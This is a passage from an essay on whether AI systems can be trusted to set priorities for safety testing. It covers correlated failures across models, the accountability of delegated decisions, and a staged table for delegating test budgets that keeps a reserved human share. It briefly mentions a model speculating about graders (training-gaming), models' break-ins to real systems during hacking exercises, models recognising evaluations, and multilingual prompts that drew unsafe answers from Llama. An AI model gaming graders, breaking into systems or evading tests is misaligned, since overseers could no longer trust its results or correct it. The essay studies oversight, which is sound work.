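One way to get more out of several models is to choose them for measured differences instead of by company. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to the same open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' answers compressed together. Answers that share a lot of structure compress better as a pair. They subtracted the part due to length and the mix of characters, and used the remainder as a measure of difference. Models that differed more by this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated sets of benchmarks. When groups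 of five models answered by majority vote, groups chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups, a useful gain that still leaves most of the errors in place.

The other way is to pool the models' suggestions instead of voting on them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. That is little use in an exam, because nobody knows which model to believe. But a list of possible tests can include every model's suggestions, and people can remove the bad ones. Voting would remove the unusual suggestions that make a second model worth asking. Pooling does produce a longer list with more false alarms.

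All of these studies used tasks with agreed answers, and most used multiple-choice questions. Models that pick the same wrong answer may well overlook the same dangers, but nobody has shown that they do. The studies also didn't measure how much an AI system's oversights overlap with a human panel's, which is the number that matters in the invented example.

### No answer key for priorities

If an AI system leaves a necessary test out of an evaluation suite, the mistake is harder to find than a wrong answer to a maths problem, because there is no result to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (2026) argue that steering research and allocating resources are tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly. They worry that AI systems could produce convincing but wrong conclusions about safety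 even without intending sabotage.

People make bad choices about research too, but an AI's mistakes will probably be harder to catch. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers don't see. An AI will also make some mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tip off the model it is testing.

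Asking another AI to check the priorities doesn't solve this problem. *Pramana* (2026) describes a regress in which measuring an AI judge's accuracy takes correct answers or a stronger judge, and the stronger judge needs checking as well. Agreement between models is weak reassurance because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows, shared errors that are consistent with each other leave no contradiction to detect.

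*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) distinguishes between searching within a threat model and widening it. A threat model is the set of harms, attacks and situations that an evaluation considers, and widening it means adding kinds of harm that nobody had listed. Gaikwad accepts the results showing that automated tools search better than people. But he argues that using such a tool to search an English-language list more intensively will not reveal that the list relies too heavily on English. He would score searching and widening separately, and measure widening by how quickly evaluators raise harms that nobody had catalogued.

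Tests in other fields have missed serious problems. Academic cryptographers spent years testing the mathematics of their systems, but Ross Anderson's 1993 survey of cash-machine fraud traced almost all of it to faulty implementation and human procedures. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen in the blood, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The original tests were sound for what they covered, and better versions of them would not have exposed either problem.

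Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, using harmful requests from a standard English benchmark and machine translations of them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English, but 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in the other languages. The exact rates are unreliable because the labelling was also automated, but the result shows that an English test can miss failures. Nobody asked an AI system which languages to test, so the experiment doesn't show whether one could have suggested Yoruba.

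That is the weak point in his argument, because the tools he discusses optimize attacks within a list, whereas a general model can be told to look for what the list lacks. Mythos Preview did this when it raised training-gaming. But it had access to staff discussions in which Opus 4.8's speculation about graders was already the main worry, so it may have pulled together what people had noticed without noticing anything new. Anthropic also had to tell it to avoid earlier reviews, because without that instruction it found its own review of the previous model and wrote a very similar one, which would be likely to miss new dangers.

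Gaikwad says he would be proved wrong if an automated tester confined to an English-centred list found harms specific to other places as often as evaluators from those places do. A fair test of whether AI can set priorities should also let the system rewrite the list.

The trial proposed earlier, which uses failures newer than a model's training data, would provide some known answers against which to check the model's priorities. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI researchers in the same way, on recently solved problems. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins in July. Someone could give Mythos 5.1 only what Anthropic knew in June and see whether its proposed tests cover hacking exercises that reach real systems. They would first have to check that none of its later training drew on the incidents. The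 trial would need many failures, because a single success could be luck, and it could include only failures that somebody eventually discovered.

### Who answers for the choice

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat delegation as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. An AI system can be given the authority to set a testing budget, but nobody can dismiss it, sue it, vote it out or call it before a parliament in any way that matters to it.

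If an AI system allocates no money to testing for biased hiring advice, and a model then rejects thousands of qualified applicants, the developer could reply that no employee made that funding decision. An applicant would have even less basis for a challenge than under the EU's code, which at least requires a company to record its own reasons.

Making a named person responsible for approving the list works if that person has the time and knowledge to disagree with it. A manager who receives 300 ranked tests the evening before a launch will probably approve them. Bowkis and colleagues warn that reviewers who must check a lot of AI-generated work quickly are more likely to miss mistakes.

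A better reply from defenders of delegation is that many human choices are hardly accountable either. OpenAI never said which of its criteria persuasion failed to meet, and the NSA's benchmark is secret. An AI system's ranking could be more open than these. If a developer published the instructions, the evidence and the weights, outsiders could rerun the ranking with their own weights and see how the results differ. The invented budget at the start showed that even a small change can replace most of the tests.

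The model's own explanation would be a poor substitute for those materials. Anthropic has admitted that it relied too much on Claude's statements about what Claude believed. Publishing the priority weights also doesn't settle who should choose them. That choice is a value judgment, and an AI system doesn't gain the right to make it by having more computing power or having read more. People can set the weights themselves and have a model do the calculations.

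### Degrees of delegation

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, want organizations to write down what they delegate to an AI system, how much authority it has, who oversees it and how people take control back. They say these decisions are usually buried in prompts and software settings. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes "justified delegation" as a standard for extending a system's authority. The system must show that it is competent, stays within its authorization, reveals the results and side effects of its actions, and returns to a safe state when its assumptions fail. For a test suite, the safe state could be the last list that people approved.

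Applied to priority-setting, these ideas suggest four arrangements, with conditions for moving from each to the next.

| Arrangement | Safeguards | Evidence needed before going further |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposes tests, people decide | Several models chosen for measured differences; any one of them can add a proposal; people publish their reasons for rejecting serious ones | Proposals catch later failures that the human panel missed, without too many false alarms |
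| AI drafts the full ranking and budget, people amend and approve it | People set the weights and write their own list before they see the draft; published reasons; planted gaps | Over several releases, the draft misses no more than the people's own list, and the two miss different things |
| AI spends most of the budget, people keep a reserved share | People spend their share on risks that the AI ranked low, with advice from those affected; they can restore the old list | The reserved share stops finding serious failures that the AI overlooked, including in neglected languages and groups |
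| AI sets all the priorities | Outside audits, planted gaps, published reasons and a power to revoke | A proven way to check priorities without a separate human search, and public acceptance of the arrangement |

Anthropic's review of Opus 4.8 is a limited version of the first arrangement, with one model from the same family. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in testing, where AI judges score conversations and pass the most worrying ones to people. The risk at this level is small because a bad proposal wastes only the time it takes to reject it. People can still come to rely on the list they are given, which is a reason to write their own first.

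Organizers could directly test whoever sets the priorities by planting gaps in the suite. They could take 50 known failure types, remove every trace of them from the current suite and its documents, and ask both a human panel and an AI system what is missing. Suppose each misses 10. If their misses were independent, about two would be the same, so 8 shared misses would be a strong sign of shared blind spots. The exercise would therefore estimate the number that the invented example had to assume. Even an AI system that found all 50 could still be missing up to about 6% of such gaps, at 95% confidence. It might also recognize the exercise as a test or remember the failures from its training, and the exercise can only cover gaps that somebody already knows about.

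The reserved human share addresses that last problem, because people can spend it on things that neither the organizers nor the AI expected. It should be large enough to pay for real tests, and the AI should have no say in how people spend it. Bowkis and colleagues give people a similar role even in their sketch of a late stage of automation, where AI systems invent new lines of research but people still decide who gets the resources, much as a funding body does.

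Existing evidence supports the first arrangement and trials of the second alongside the normal process. Nobody has yet published the comparison with later failures that would justify giving an AI system control of the money. Even if AI systems scored better, full delegation would abolish the reserved share, which is the main way people find out what the AI has been overlooking. A system that had earned its authority could then get worse without anyone noticing.
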